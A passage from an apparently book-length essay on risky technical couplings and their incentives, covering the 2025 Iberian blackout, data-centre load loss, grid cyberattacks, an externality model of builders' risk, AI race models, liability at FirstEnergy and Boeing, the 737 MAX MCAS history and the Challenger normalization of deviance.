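| 12:33:21 | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco trip | |

With the small units included, Spain had lost more than 2,500 MW by 12:33:18. Each plant that tripped stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and tripped more plants. This is the same feedback as in portfolio insurance, with voltage in place of price.

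*Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports a last reading of 434 kV on one connection at Badajoz. At Granada, it reports only 417.9 kV on the transformer's 400 kV side, below even the 420 kV limit that most of Europe uses. EPRI thinks the voltage had probably risen too far on the transformer's other side, nominally 220 kV. Transformers can adjust their own ratio to correct this, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before the first adjustment.

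Automatic load shedding started in both countries as the frequency fell. The panel found that it worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, where cutting off customers restores the balance. Here it also took load off lines whose voltage was already too high, which EPRI suggests may have made the overvoltage worse. Meanwhile, the direct-current connection kept exporting a constant amount of power to France until 12:33:24, even though the grid supplying it was running out of power. According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal lost 5,900 MW, all the demand in both countries. Restoring supply took up to 16 hours.

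Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, which could have helped, but operators had to connect them by hand. Operators had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was briefly low, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use. They had 22 seconds between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism with Europe to counter the automatic disconnections that raised the voltage, and their main remedy was manual. The panel recommends automating the reactors, so in this case more automatic control would have made the grid safer.

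### What people knew before the blackout

Several of the factors behind the blackout had been in place for years, although Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called it a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026), which suggests bad luck.

Fixed power factor is the clearest example. EPRI writes that almost every other grid with a lot of renewable power gave it up ten to twenty years ago. Spain's voltage-control procedure dated from 2000, and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, proposed a new one in 2021. In a press release, the Spanish regulator, CNMC (2025), says approval took four years because European law favours paying for such services through a market and because the regulator had technical doubts about the first proposal. It ran a pilot project from July 2022, which showed that renewable plants could control voltage cheaply, and then another with industrial consumers. Red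 Eléctrica submitted a new design in March 2024, and the regulator approved it on 12 June 2025, 45 days after the blackout.

As with launch on warning, each step was reasonable on its own. The regulator, CNMC, also insists in its report on lessons from the blackout, *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026), that Spain already had rules and equipment for controlling voltage. EPRI partly agrees. It says a grid can run safely with renewables at a fixed power factor if enough other plants respond to the voltage.

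On 28 April 2025, Spain's grid did not have enough voltage control. A power station in Andalusia had become unavailable the previous evening, and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided after a security assessment that it did not need to replace the station for the rest of the 28th. EPRI says that this left fewer large generators controlling voltage than on any other day of 2025. Several of the running generators absorbed less reactive power than the rules expected. The rules allowed each generator to miss its target a quarter of the time, and owners paid no penalty if it missed more often.

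Spain's rules also permitted voltages almost as high as those at which plants were allowed to disconnect. The 400 kV grid could reach 435 kV "occasionally", a word the regulator admits nobody had defined, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, or without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

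Many Spanish solar and wind farms share a private line to the grid, and the regulator had difficulty establishing which legal entity owned some of these lines. Certifiers could test a plant's reactive power at the plant, even if it was far from the shared connection, because testing at the connection was complicated. Nobody had designed how the plants on such a line would behave together. Elsewhere on the grid, there were rules for how equipment should behave together, but nobody systematically checked that the settings followed them.

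There were also recent warnings. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage at some places in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in under two minutes and passed 440 kV. Protective devices disconnected some large grid users. Two days later, the voltage fell just as fast. In the Congreso de los Diputados's record of a parliamentary inquiry, one speaker said that companies including Iberdrola had warned Red Eléctrica about oscillations and abnormal voltages in the days before the blackout.

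Iberdrola and another utility, Endesa, also paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in blaming the grid operator. But EPRI took its account of the April voltage swings from official reports. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) lists plants belonging to both utilities among the targets of the regulator's disciplinary proceedings. CNMC (2026) says the proceedings concern long-lasting breaches and do not in themselves assign blame for the blackout.

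No European grid had collapsed in a cascade of overvoltage trips before this blackout, and it would be unfair to expect engineers to have predicted the sequence. But overvoltage trips were already familiar in Spain, and engineers needed only basic theory to see that disconnecting plants which absorb reactive power will raise the voltage. A well-tested alternative was in use abroad. The Iberian grid therefore comes close to the definition of a reckless link, although it is hard to name anyone who built it. Plant owners, the grid operator, the regulator and the ministries shared responsibility, and each controlled only part of the remedy.

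Similar failures have happened on other grids. In February 2025, a voltage dip in Sri Lanka caused rooftop solar units across the country to disconnect to protect themselves, and 22 million people lost power. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia's grid was running above its 420 kV limit when every transformer between its 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped.

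Even after the blackout, the Spanish remedy has spread slowly. The solar industry's trade body, UNEF, told pv Europe that 4.5 of a possible 32.5 gigawatts of renewable capacity take part in voltage control. It complains that renewable plants earn 1 euro for a unit of reactive power that earns a gas plant 100 to 200 euros. UNEF is lobbying for higher pay, but if its figures are right, the gap helps explain why owners are reluctant to upgrade their plants.

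### Data centres in Virginia, July 2024

Customers' equipment can protect itself too. On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 60 data centres in northern Virginia stopped drawing power from the grid at almost the same time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, described the event in a January 2025 incident review.

A surge arrester, a device that protects against lightning, failed on a 230 kV line. Relays disconnected the line and then reconnected it automatically, which is standard practice because most faults clear almost immediately. This fault persisted, and the repeated attempts to reconnect caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. A data centre's batteries can easily cover one such dip. But many of the data centres had equipment that counted the dips and, after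 three within a minute, switched the building to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand.

It was reasonable for the utility to reconnect its line automatically and for the data centres not to trust a supply that kept faltering, but these settings, which belonged to different companies, caused trouble in combination. With less demand, the frequency rose slightly and the voltage rose more, so grid operators had to switch off equipment that supplied reactive power. Nobody else lost electricity. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a big power station, but few had considered losing that much demand at once.

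NERC set up a task force on large loads and, in September 2025, issued an alert recommending that grid companies model these customers properly and agree with them on how their equipment should respond to a disturbance. The companies had to report back to NERC but did not have to adopt the recommendations. NERC addressed the alert to grid companies because its standards did not cover the data centres' owners.

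Pinker could reasonably claim this as a success for his account, because the near miss hurt no one and investigators published its causes within six months. But the Spanish engineers who saw the voltage surge on 22 April had only six days before the blackout.

### Why grid controls are on the network

All the devices described so far act on their own measurements. Grid companies also connect equipment to remote control rooms, so one operator can open and close switches at hundreds of substations. Otherwise they would have to staff every site or send a crew for each change. After the 2025 blackout, Red Eléctrica carried out more than 7,000 remote switching operations to restore the Spanish grid (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Doing this by hand would have taken far longer.

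Early remote controls mostly used private lines. Companies later moved many of them onto ordinary computer networks, which cost less and let office staff see live data. Manufacturers could also service their equipment without visiting it. These savings mattered more with wind and solar farms, because there are thousands of them and most have no staff on site.

Attackers can use the same connections. In December 2015, hackers used stolen passwords to enter the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened switches remotely, cutting off about 225,000 customers for several hours. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand, which they could do only because the old manual controls still worked.

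On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, found that the attackers got in through security devices reachable from the internet, some of which did not require a second proof of identity at login. The attackers damaged control equipment and cut the farms' communications with the grid company. The farms kept generating electricity, but the company could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

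Censys, a company that scans the internet, reported finding more than 145,000 industrial control services open to the public internet in November 2024, about 48,000 of them in the United States. Bitsight, a security-rating company that counts differently, put the worldwide figure at about 180,000 at the end of that year, up from 160,000 at the start. Only some of these belong to power grids. Others run water pumps, factories or office heating, and finding a device online does not prove that a stranger could control it.

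Putting a controller on the public internet with a factory password is reckless, though remote control itself need not be, as the Spanish restoration shows. The danger is obvious, and a private connection with a second login check costs little compared with the equipment it protects. This is a clearer case of a reckless link than either blackout, because the owner alone could fix it, without waiting for a regulator or a neighbouring company.

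The remedies for the Iberian blackout will probably create more remote connections. Grid operators could not see or control most of Spain's small rooftop solar units as they disconnected, and the expert panel wants real-time information about such units on each local line. Collecting this information means connecting equipment owned by households and small businesses, few of which employ anyone to keep it secure.

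## Who gains from a link and who pays when it fails

A household that leaves its solar equipment poorly secured saves itself some trouble. If an attacker uses the equipment to disturb the grid, the household loses power for an evening, but nearly all the harm falls on other people. Economists call harm that a decision imposes on others a negative externality. It can lead even sensible, well-informed builders to create a dangerous link.

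### The builder's calculation

Let G be what a link earns its builder each year, p the yearly chance that it fails disastrously, L the total loss from a failure, and B the part of that loss that the builder bears. A builder who cares only about money goes ahead when

G > p × B.

If nobody else gains from the link, society should want it only when

G > p × L.

Suppose a link earns $10 million a year and has a 1 percent yearly chance of a failure costing $5 billion, of which the builder would bear $200 million. The builder's expected loss is $2 million a year, which leaves an expected profit of $8 million. Society's expected loss is $50 million a year, five times what the link earns. At any yearly chance of failure between 0.2 and 5 percent, the builder would keep a link that society should reject.

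The same gap discourages builders from buying safeguards. A safeguard that cost $3 million a year and halved the chance of failure would save society an expected $25 million a year but save the builder only $1 million, so the builder would not buy it. A link can therefore be reckless even if its builder correctly calculated its own gains and losses.

Making builders pay for the harm they cause can discourage dangerous links, but only up to the amount a builder is able to pay. The builder in this example would give up the link if it had to bear more than $1 billion of the loss, but a firm worth $500 million cannot pay that much, and its owners usually don't have to cover the rest. Full liability can also prevent useful links. If customers gained $60 million a year from this link, it would be worth having, but a builder who had to pay for every loss would drop it unless it could charge those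 customers more.

### Racing to the precipice

Competition can make builders take risks even when they would suffer from a disaster as much as anyone. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, though they think the model also fits other races with a large prize for coming first.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as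 a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins once in n races. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two effects balance:

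s × e/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(e × n),

or complete safety if that number is above 1. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own precautions seldom matter and it gives up little by cutting them. This is why more teams make the race more dangerous.

Knowing rivals' capabilities does harm in a different way, by giving the leading team a reason to cut its precautions when the race is close. If every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its precautions far enough that the runner-up would not gain by cutting further and overtaking it. The winner's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.1, the winner runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. Teams that can't see how close the race is can't cut their precautions in response.

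The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2 and e is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both effects have exceptions. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to win. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

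The results depend on a large prize for finishing first, precautions that slow a team down, and enmity between teams. When enmity (e) is 0, every team chooses complete safety. In the model, teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking, which real builders rarely do. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every firm. The winner therefore gains nothing by leaving others to bear the loss, and takes the risk to avoid losing to a rival.

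A penalty that fell only on the team responsible would change its choice. Suppose that this team's payoff after a disaster is −d instead of 0. For teams that know nobody's capability, the balance becomes

(s × e − (1 − s) × d)/µ = (1 + d)/n.

With five teams, µ at 2, and both e and d at 1, safety rises from 0.4 to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 60 percent to 10 percent. Liability could therefore slow a race if courts still function after the disaster and the responsible team still has something to lose.

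*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result for the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. In its model, firms deploy early however large the shared catastrophe would be, whereas standard investment theory predicts that they will wait when a mistake would be very costly. This can happen, for example, when a rival will deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. Holding back would not prevent the catastrophe, so the firm faces the same loss either way and that loss does not affect its choice.

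*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that rivals' behaviour is fixed. It argues that racing is not in a racer's own interest, because it makes opponents more likely to race and because advocates of racing overestimate the prize. Much depends on whether one player's restraint affects the others. A trading firm that drops out of the race for speed does not slow its competitors. Two governments that watch each other closely have a better chance of slowing each other, since each can make its restraint depend on the other's.

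### What FirstEnergy paid

The 2003 blackout closely fits the builder's calculation. The economist Lynne Kiesling, citing the official investigation, puts U.S. losses at $4 billion to $10 billion. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, settled its shareholders' lawsuits for $89.9 million. According to the Business Journal's *FirstEnergy Settles Securities and Derivative Lawsuits*, insurers paid $71.92 million of that and the company paid $17.98 million, or 3 cents a share.

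The company's part was less than half a percent of even the lower estimate of the losses. The plaintiffs were shareholders, so the money did not compensate people who had lost power. The shareholders were also suing over a long shutdown at a nuclear plant and over restated accounts.

People who had lost power found it harder to sue. A class action alleging gross negligence and recklessness sought compensation for everyone in the United States affected by the blackout. In *Ippolito v. First Energy Corp*, Judge Sweeney (2004) upheld its dismissal because complaints about a utility's service had to go to the state regulator first. In an earlier case about a gas company, Ohio's supreme court had barred a trial court from hearing the claim, despite the trial court's objection that this regulator could not award damages.

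FirstEnergy faced little risk of fines because the grid's reliability rules were voluntary. According to NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS*, investigators found that the industry's disregard of those rules had "contributed significantly" to the blackout, and they called for clear penalties.

If FirstEnergy had stood to lose only $18 million, a 1 percent yearly chance of such a blackout would have cost it an expected $180,000 a year, and society at least $40 million. On those figures, a utility would gain from any cut in tree-trimming that saved more than $180,000 a year. FirstEnergy also had legal fees and lost sales, so its real loss was larger, but it would have had to be more than 200 times the $18 million to match the public's loss.

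Congress made reliability standards enforceable in 2005. FirstEnergy noted in a later filing that the law lets utilities recover all prudent costs of meeting them through customers' rates. Penalties for violating the standards raise B, the builder's own loss. Cost recovery lowers G, the builder's gain, because a utility gains less by skimping on work that its customers pay for. Both apply before anything fails, so they don't depend on suing a utility after a blackout.

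### What Boeing paid

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Boeing bore much more of the loss than FirstEnergy did. In 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge, including $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a $243.6 million penalty (Levin, 2021, *Boeing to pay $2.5 billion to settle 737 Max fraud charge*).

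Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The company accepted a second penalty of $243.6 million and promised the families another $444.5 million under the Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). The two agreements total about $3.2 billion, excluding the $455 million that Boeing agreed to spend on its own compliance, quality and safety programmes. Regulators also grounded the aircraft for 20 months, which cost the company billions more, although Fortune (2024) reports that orders recovered from 2021 to 2023.

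Prosecutors criminally charged Boeing with deceiving regulators about the software, and the fine was based on what Boeing had gained. In the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), the department and Boeing agreed that the gain was $243.6 million and set the total fine at twice that amount, the legal maximum for a fine based on gain. A fine of twice the gain deters a firm that weighs the two only if the firm thinks it will more likely than not have to pay. If the authorities would discover the deception only after a crash, and the chance of a crash was 1 in 100, the expected fine would be 2 percent of the gain.

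Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025. He wrote that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability" (Fortune, 2025), but held that he could not block it merely because he disagreed with the government. Prosecutors had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and spare it any further punishment. The families' unsuccessful appeal ended in June 2026, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

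The deception was still a bad bet for Boeing. A gain of $243.6 million would have justified risking $3.2 billion in payments only if the chance of disaster was below about 8 percent, and the cost of the grounding makes that threshold much lower. Either the people involved thought a disaster was very unlikely or they did not consider it at all. Their incentives may also have differed from the company's, because an employee who saves a firm money can get credit for it years before anything goes wrong.

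### What liability cannot fix

The broker Knight Capital bore the full $460 million loss from its failure, yet it had not required a second technician to check its servers. If that check had cost $10,000 a year, cutting the yearly chance of such a loss by just 1 in 46,000 would have justified it. Greater liability would have given the firm little more reason to require the check.

A builder acts on the chance of failure that it believes in, which may be far from the true one. If q is the builder's estimate, it goes ahead when

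G > q × B.

Liability makes the builder bear more of the loss (B) but does not directly correct its estimate of the chance of failure (q). Suppose the builder in the first example had to bear the entire $5 billion but thought the yearly chance of failure was 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. It would expect to lose $5 million a year, less than the $10 million the link earns, and would still go ahead. To deter it, damages would have to exceed $10 billion, twice the actual harm.

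Liability can indirectly improve risk estimates, because a firm with more to lose has more reason to investigate, and an insurer can charge more for a dangerous design. But an insurer has no claims to learn from when a type of failure has never happened. Insurance that pays most of what a firm owes, as FirstEnergy's did, also weakens the firm's incentive to investigate unless premiums rise with the risk.

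Liability is therefore a good remedy in FirstEnergy's case, where a solvent company could leave others to bear most of the loss. It could not have helped Knight much, because Knight needed someone to ask what the old code would do if it ran. Boeing's case looks closer to Knight's, although a larger expected penalty might have made its managers check more carefully what their employees were telling regulators.

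### When the operator takes the blame

Even where the law makes builders liable, investigators and the public may blame someone else. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which the nearest human operator was blamed despite having only limited control over the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator in a "moral crumple zone" absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

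After the Three Mile Island accident, newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish points out that a filter had been clogging for weeks while managers chose to keep the reactor running, and that the control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level.

She found the same pattern after Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and the pilots had mishandled a recoverable stall. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but the ones on that aircraft had not yet been replaced.

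In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off whenever the software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but did not charge Uber.

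Elish accepts that operators make real mistakes. The Uber driver, for example, was looking down before the crash. She studies how people perceive blame, not how courts assign liability, but the two are hard to separate. American regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and she notes that courts have consistently upheld this even as autopilots have taken over most of the flying.

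Blame can also fall on junior staff who were not at the controls. Boeing attributed the deception of regulators to two low-level employees, and in its 2021 agreement the Justice Department likewise identified "two of the Company's 737 MAX Flight Technical Pilots" as the deceivers. Prosecutors tried one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

An operator who takes the blame lowers B for the designer. If the builder in the first example expected to shift three quarters of its $200 million loss in this way, it would keep the link at any yearly chance of failure below 20 percent, instead of 5 percent. Its estimate of that chance may also become less accurate, because when investigators record an accident as pilot error, other manufacturers have less reason to look for the same fault in their own designs.

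Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Blame went to the manufacturer, partly because the accidents became widely known only after months of inquiry. The technicians also could not have known about the fault, since the machine indicated that it had not delivered the dose. At Three Mile Island the operators had alarms and controls, so people could ask why they had not used them properly. A designer worried about blame therefore has a reason to give someone a screen and an override switch, even if that person will rarely have the time or information to use them.

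## How a small automatic function grows into a dangerous one

Boeing's managers probably did not knowingly accept a large chance of a 737 MAX crash, since the crashes cost the company billions of dollars. The history of the aircraft's flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), helps explain how they accepted that risk without noticing. MCAS began as a weak function for a manoeuvre that airline passengers never experience. Boeing then made it stronger and easier to trigger, but did not redo the safety analysis to match.

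The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its judgements are harsh, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test notes at length.

### An old airframe with new engines

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient rival, the Airbus A320neo, and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. It decided to put larger engines on the 737, which dated from 1967 and sat so low that the existing engines cleared the ground by 17 inches. To make room, engineers mounted the new ones further forward and higher.

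This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. The problem appeared in the wind-up turn, a tight, fast turn that aircraft must perform to be certified. The control column's resistance should build smoothly as the pilot pulls back, but on the MAX it slackened. Engineers considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then chose software called MCAS. It would push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a large adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS could do this without a pilot's approval, so it automatically linked a sensor to one of the aircraft's most powerful controls.

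Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost its customers money. In May 2013 the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, stated the target as no more than 16 hours of training, at a level pilots can complete on a computer. He listed a side effect of adding MCAS among the threats to that target. When an engineer proposed a computed airspeed reading to check against the measured one, as on Boeing's 787, managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might require simulator training.

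A few weeks after Teal's email, a group of Boeing employees discussed what to call MCAS. An entry in the company's database read, "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." The group worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an older function that also moves the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, agreed to the plan.

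Boeing told the committee that its staff had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and had described it as new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the function's existence. But Boeing gave it little prominence from the start. According to Insurance Journal (2020), MCAS took up two lines of text in 482 slides at a technical briefing in May 2012.

### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

In its first version, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when speed, angle of attack and G-force (the extra load that a tight turn puts on an aircraft) were all high.

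Early in 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly when it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing decided to extend MCAS, the software it already had for a similar problem. The force of air on a surface falls with the square of the speed, so at half the speed the surface has to move about four times as far to have the same effect. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a version that worked at low speeds and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. A slow approach to a stall does not produce a high G-force, so Boeing had to remove the requirement for one before MCAS could activate. The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS* reports that a single sensor could now trigger the system.

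Each change had an engineering reason, like the steps that led to launch on warning. Together they greatly increased the danger of a false reading, because MCAS could also activate again after the pilot had corrected it. A pilot who reverses 1.5 degrees after each activation more than cancels a push of 0.6 degrees, but falls another degree behind with each push of 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times points out that the repeated activations effectively gave MCAS unlimited power.

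Boeing's engineers had discussed repeated activation and, according to a presentation the company later gave the FAA, judged it no worse than a single activation. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no response from the pilot.

### One sensor and a few seconds

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on any flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of such damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

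Boeing accepted a single sensor because it rated the consequences of a malfunction as less than catastrophic. Regulators grade failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and FAA guidance is that no single failure should cause a catastrophe. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes Indonesian investigators as giving Boeing's rating as "Major", while BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing, FAA oversight of 737 Max was flawed* gives it as "hazardous". Both may be right, since Boeing's test notes use "hazardous" for a malfunction during a wind-up turn. BNN Bloomberg adds that even a "hazardous" rating should have led Boeing to use more than one sensor.

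Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they all train for, and cut power to the stabilizer within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one test pilot did this, but another took more than ten seconds and judged the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether they should assume some pilots would be too slow and raise the rating, but they kept the lower one. Boeing recorded the slow pilot's result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

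The simulator tests also left out most of what a crew would face. A faulty angle-of-attack sensor can make the control column shake to warn of a stall and produce false speed and altitude readings. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, found that Boeing had never tested how pilots would respond to all of these at once.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against him, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty. A colleague wrongly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A third engineer did not consider repeated activation a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting it could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim" (a badly set stabilizer). A meeting on 22 June concluded that MCAS did not need to be redesigned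 for a false reading, partly because it was "small in comparison" with other systems that would react, although Boeing had made it about four times as powerful less than three months earlier.

Boeing also had a safer version of MCAS on its KC-46 military tanker. That version used at least two sensors, could move the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the column. MCAS on the MAX was a reckless link because Boeing's engineers had raised the danger in writing and the company had a practical alternative.

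On 28 October 2018 the crew of a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor survived because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabilizer. Afterwards the captain reported several warnings but not that the crew had used the cutoff switches. The next day's crew fought more than 20 activations of the automatic function before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that the Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the single sensor and the missing log entry. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after four activations. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of that investigation, also attributes the loss of control to false data from a single sensor.

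### Why the paperwork fell behind

The Seattle Times reported that FAA officials still believed MCAS could move the stabilizer by only 0.6 units. Boeing disputed this in a statement to the newspaper, saying that the FAA had considered the final configuration during certification.

Both accounts can be partly true. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data* (2020), the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the expansion, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans or preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed function.

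The FAA had also handed much of the checking to Boeing, delegating 79 of the 91 certification plans by November 2016. It originally kept approval of the two main safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated both in the last few months before it certified the aircraft in March 2017. FAA staff and Boeing wrote 88 issue papers on unusual features of the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The Seattle Times' *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that the FAA did not make its own detailed analysis until January 2019, after the Lion Air crash.

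Information also failed to reach people inside Boeing. Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. On the day of that approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, because it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That description fitted the version before the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether he knew about the new one.

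None of this necessarily broke the rules. In *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*, Gates describes a presentation in which Boeing told the FAA there had been "no process violation or non-compliance". Auditors at the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, they concluded that weaknesses in that process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

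### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a similar failure in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a booster rocket joint.

The designers had expected no hot gas to reach these rings, but engineers found erosion on one after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. They tested the seals, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still work, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup, so they accepted the damage and kept flying. When they found more erosion after later flights, they compared it with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which an organization comes to treat a breach of its safety norms as normal because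 no disaster has followed.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, argued that the cold might stop the rings from sealing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) says that, because of pressure to keep to the schedule, engineers who once had to show that a launch was safe now had to show that it was unsafe. They could not, and their managers overruled them.

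Vaughan's account can be true even if nobody weighed lives against money. NASA's engineers recorded the erosion openly and sincerely thought the shuttle safe to fly. MCAS fits this account imperfectly, because it had no long run of airline flights to make anyone complacent before Boeing expanded it, and because the plan to avoid calling it a new function was deliberate. But the engineers who called MCAS "small" in June 2016 resemble NASA's, because they relied on a judgement that the redesign had made out of date.

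### Rasmussen's boundaries

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in 1997 the pressures that produce such drift. He pictured an organization's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organization, crossing the second gives staff more work than they can manage, and crossing the third causes an accident. Managers push work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier methods. Both pressures move it towards the accident boundary unless something counters them.

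Some boundaries are also easier to see than others. A firm gets regular figures on its costs, and employees know when they are overworked, but they may learn where the accident boundary was only by crossing it. Backup systems make the accident boundary even harder to see, because someone can weaken one safeguard and see no effect while the others still work.

Reviewing changes one at a time does not necessarily stop the drift. If each of ten changes removes a tenth of the remaining safety margin, each looks minor compared with the previous version, but together they leave only about 35 percent (0.9^10) of the original margin. To see the total loss, a reviewer has to compare the latest version with the first.

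Rasmussen's model explains Boeing's choices well. Competition with Airbus pushed Boeing to cut costs, and Boeing also wanted to avoid extra certification work and longer manuals. The model's weakness is that nobody can measure how close a company is to the accident boundary. Almost every company tries to save money and effort, and most never have a disaster, so these pressures alone predict very little.

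### What 24 safe flights prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. Suppose that every flight had the same chance p of disaster. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. The highest value of p that would still produce such a run at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117.

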